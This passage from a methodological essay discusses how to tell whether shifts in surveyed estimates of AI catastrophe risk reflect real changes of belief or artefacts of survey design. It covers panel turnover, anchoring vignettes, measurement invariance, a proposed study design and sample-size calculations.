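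Economists have the longest experience with panels of forecasters. *Do Survey Joiners and Leavers Differ from Regular Participants?* (Clements, 2021) examined 96 quarterly rounds of an American survey of professional forecasters. On average 39 people answered each round, of whom 1.4 were new. At that rate, more than a quarter of the panel could be new after two years. Clements found that newcomers and people about to leave gave less accurate probability forecasts of inflation, though for leavers the difference was no longer clear once he allowed for lasting differences between individuals. Because he measured accuracy and not whether newcomers' forecasts were higher or lower, his results show that turnover can matter, but not which way it would push an average. He also cites evidence that fewer forecasters answer a European survey when the outlook is uncertain. If AI experts behave similarly,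 the rounds just after a surprising new model could be the least representative.

Following only people who answer both rounds, as LEAP did with its matched panel, prevents turnover from changing the average, but it doesn't show how everyone else's views changed. Engelberg and colleagues suggested calculating limits on the average change for the whole group by assuming that the missing people changed no more than the most extreme people who answered twice. Suppose 80 people answer both rounds and 20 answer only one. The 80 lower their estimates by one point on average, with individual changes ranging from a fall of six points to a rise of four. If the other 20 all lowered their estimates by six points, the average for all 100 would fall by two points, and if they all raised them by four, it would not change. These limits are too narrow if people left because their views had changed dramatically.

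Matched panels have their own weakness, panel conditioning, in which answering earlier rounds affects later answers. A panellist asked for a probability of catastrophe may read more about AI afterwards, and her views may then diverge from those of the rest of her field. Or she may repeat last year's number to seem consistent, which would hide a change in her belief.

### Fixed descriptions as anchors

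Researchers can check some survey answers against an outside standard. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009) gives the example of comparing public records with people's own reports of whether they voted. No record exists of the true chance of an AI catastrophe, so researchers have to build fixed reference points into the survey itself.

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, did this with short descriptions of imaginary people, called anchoring vignettes. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. The Chinese respondents reported more, even though Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. Respondents also rated five imaginary people on the same scale, including Moses, who can't vote and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents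 rated their own say below his. When King and colleagues compared each respondent's self-rating with that respondent's ratings of the vignettes, the ranking of the two countries reversed.

The same method can keep the meaning of an AI question constant across rounds. In every round, respondents rate the danger of the best current AI and of the systems in a fixed set of written descriptions. On a seven-point scale, a researcher might rate the best current AI at 4, a system that does a day's work at 3, and one that completes month-long projects at 5. Two years later, she might again rate the best current AI at 4, but the other two at 2 and 3. Her rating of the best current AI hasn't changed, but she now considers it more dangerous than the system that completes month-long projects.

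King and colleagues assume that each respondent uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the main question, and that all respondents understand a vignette in the same way. The second assumption may fail over time. "AI that does a day's programming work" will describe a stronger system in 2028 if programmers get more done in a day by then. LEAP's definition of artificial general intelligence avoids this problem by comparing AI with professionals' performance in 2025.

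The method works less well for AI risk. Moses has the same say in government whoever rates him, so any difference in his ratings must come from how people use the scale. But people may change their minds about how dangerous an AI system is, even when its description stays the same. A respondent who rates every description lower than before may be less worried, or may just be using lower numbers. Fixed descriptions therefore guard against redefinition, but they can't rule out that respondents have recalibrated the scale.

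To detect recalibration, the survey also needs a question about a risk that people have little reason to revise, such as the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth within ten years. If estimates for asteroids and AI fall together, people are probably using numbers differently. This check need not be expensive, because King and colleagues show that researchers can give anchors to a random part of the sample or include them in only some rounds.

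### Do the questions still belong together?

Tests of measurement invariance look for redefinition in the answers themselves. They require several questions about the same attitude, such as the chances of extinction, of permanent loss of control and of a pandemic made with AI. Statisticians treat each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × underlying concern + error

A question's loading is how strongly the answer depends on a person's underlying concern. If people still understand the questions the same way, the loadings should be similar in both rounds. Suppose news of escaped agents leads people to read "loss of control" as an agent that gets loose for a week. Almost everyone might then consider it likely, whether or not they fear extinction, and the loading for that question would fall.

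Schmitt and colleagues test increasingly strict hypotheses. They first check whether the same underlying attitudes exist in both rounds and are related in the same way, and if not, they infer redefinition. They then check whether the loadings are equal, and if not, they infer recalibration. These tests would miss a change in which everyone subtracted two points from every answer, because the relationships between answers would stay the same. Comparing intercepts would show whether a single question had shifted relative to the others, but only an outside anchor, such as the asteroid question, can show whether all of them have shifted by the same amount.

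Other methods have respondents make the comparison themselves. In a "then" rating, people say in the second round how they would have answered in the first, and the gap between that and their original answer measures recalibration. Schmitt and colleagues tried this with 110 students who rated a course. The students remembered a somewhat better opinion of the course than they had reported, which could reflect a new standard or faulty memory. Memory would be a bigger problem in surveys about AI risk, because respondents would know what had happened since the first round. Schmitt and colleagues also compared three sets of techniques on the same students. Two gave fairly similar results and the third gave different ones, so a single test is not enough to establish whether a change is real.

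Bedeian and colleagues instead ask for ideal ratings alongside actual ones, and treat any movement in the ideal as a change in the scale or the concept. Terborg (1982) warned in *On the Measurement and Control of Beta Change* that this technique could cause serious problems of interpretation. It would be especially unsuitable for the danger line because a person's ideal level of risk is close to her risk tolerance. Researchers using it would mistake a real rise in tolerance for a change in the measure.

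### Changing a question without breaking the series

Sometimes a question has to change because its wording is flawed or out of date. The safest method is to use both the old and new wordings for one round, giving each respondent one at random. Suppose the old question produced a mean of 10% in 2026. In 2027 the old wording produces 9% and the new one 14%. The new wording adds about five points, and the mean on the old wording has fallen by one. An analyst who used only the new wording in 2027 would have reported a rise of four points.

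LEAP could use this method to repair its question on rapid progress by asking half the panel for a forecast of votes and the other half for a plain probability. Zhang and colleagues could have separated the effect of their new HLMI definition from the effect of new respondents by randomly assigning the newcomers to the old or new definition.

If an overlap is impossible, it helps to know which way the new wording should push the answers. Zhang and colleagues set a stricter standard for AI milestones, which could only push dates later. They could therefore read an earlier date as a real change of belief, while a later date could come from a change of belief or from the new wording. The forecast for AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds moved from 2020 to 2022, perhaps only because the new question required someone to do it.

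### A study that could detect drift

A study designed for this purpose would combine these repairs and measure both parts of the danger line. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Write five descriptions and never change them.** The first system completes tasks that take a skilled person a day. The second also completes month-long projects unaided. The third can also do all the work of a leading AI company's researchers. The fourth also outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost every non-physical job, and the fifth far outperforms the best human teams at every intellectual task. Each can do everything the previous one can, so nobody can dispute their order. All comparisons are with people in 2025.
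2. **Ask for the conditional risk of each.** Respondents assume that companies and governments around the world use the system for ten years, with the safeguards of 2026. They estimate the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity or permanently takes control in that time. A fixed ten-year period prevents the calendar effect.
3. **Ask about tolerance separately.** What is the highest chance of that outcome that they would accept for the system's benefits? Half the sample should answer this before the risk questions, in case people adjust one answer to justify the other.
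4. **Ask whether developers should be allowed to build each system.** People who merely feel safer might approve of a stronger system without changing either number.
5. **Include the checks.** These are the asteroid question and a loose question about "highly capable AI".
6. **Return to the same people every year, and survey a fresh sample alongside them.** Both groups should come from the same kind of list and get the same invitation.

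Asking respondents which of the five systems marks their danger line would be simpler, but King and colleagues found that a similar shortcut worked less well. They asked people to choose the vignette closest to their own situation, and part of the problem was that people struggled to keep all the vignettes in mind.

The fresh sample helps measure drop-out and conditioning. Suppose the panel averaged 10% in the first year, and in the second year the remaining members average 8% while the fresh sample averages 10%. If those members had averaged 9% in the first year, drop-out accounts for about one point of the two-point gap, and panel conditioning may account for the other.

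### How many people it needs

The target is a shift of 0.2 in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of no catastrophe. A shift that size would raise an estimate of 5% to about 6%. Log-odds suit small risks because a move from 1% to 2% is much larger in log-odds than one from 50% to 51%.

A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real shift and a 5% chance of a false alarm, which correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard errors. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1, the number of matched people is

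*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.2² = 196

Two fresh samples need far more, because differences between people obscure the change. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 in each year, each sample needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.2² ≈ 1,570

The panel's advantage depends on people giving similar answers each year. If each year's answers have a standard deviation of 2 and the changes between years have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the two years is 0.875. If the correlation is 0.5, the panel needs about 785 people. Smith and Stephenson point out in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments* that researchers repeat questions to measure both error and true change. A pilot should therefore ask some people the same questions again after two weeks. If the two-week changes have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the yearly changes 1, noise accounts for 64% of the variance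 in yearly changes.

The study must also recruit extra people to allow for losses. If it lost 23%, as LEAP did between its first two waves, it would need to start with about 255 people to finish with 196. Zhang and colleagues got usable matched forecasts from 49 of 352 people after three years, and at that rate the study would need to start with about 1,400. A panel of 111 people, the size of the national security survey, could detect a rise from 5% to 6.4% if everyone returned.

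A small fresh sample is only a rough check on panel conditioning. With 196 panellists and 500 newcomers, the study could reliably detect a gap only if it was at least as large as the one between 5% and nearly 8%.

In log-odds, someone who moves from 0.1% to 0.01% changes the total as much as 12 people who move from 5% to 6%, and an answer of 0% has no log-odds. The researchers should therefore decide in advance on the lowest value they will count. They should also name one of the five systems as the main test, because five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

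### Reading the results

| Explanation | Risk estimates for the five systems | Stated tolerance | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Fall most for systems in wide use | Unchanged | Estimates rise after an informative near miss |
| Complacency | Unchanged, or fall equally for tested and untested systems | Unchanged | More people would allow a stronger system; near misses reassure them |
| Higher tolerance | Unchanged | Rises | People mention larger benefits or a rival |
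| Changed question: new meaning | Unchanged | Unchanged | Estimates for "highly capable AI" change |
| Changed question: recalibrated numbers | Change | May change too | Asteroid estimates change in the same direction |
| Changed membership | Unchanged among matched people | Unchanged among matched people | The average of all respondents changes |
| Panel conditioning | Change only in the panel | May change in the panel | Fresh samples stay the same |

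Learning and complacency are the hardest to tell apart. If estimates fall from 3% to 1% for a system that does a day's work and from 30% to 28% for one that far outperforms the best human teams, learning from safe use is a plausible explanation. If both estimates fall by two-thirds, safe use alone can't justify the change, though a breakthrough in controlling AI might. The study should ask people for their reasons and check whether those who cite new research can say what it found.

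More than one explanation can be true of the same person. Suppose someone tolerates a 10% risk and puts the risk from the third system at 12% and from the fourth at 20%, so her danger line is at the third. A year later she tolerates 15% and puts the risks at 8% and 20%, so her line has moved to the fourth. She has both changed her belief about the third system and become more tolerant of risk, and either change alone would have moved her line to the fourth.
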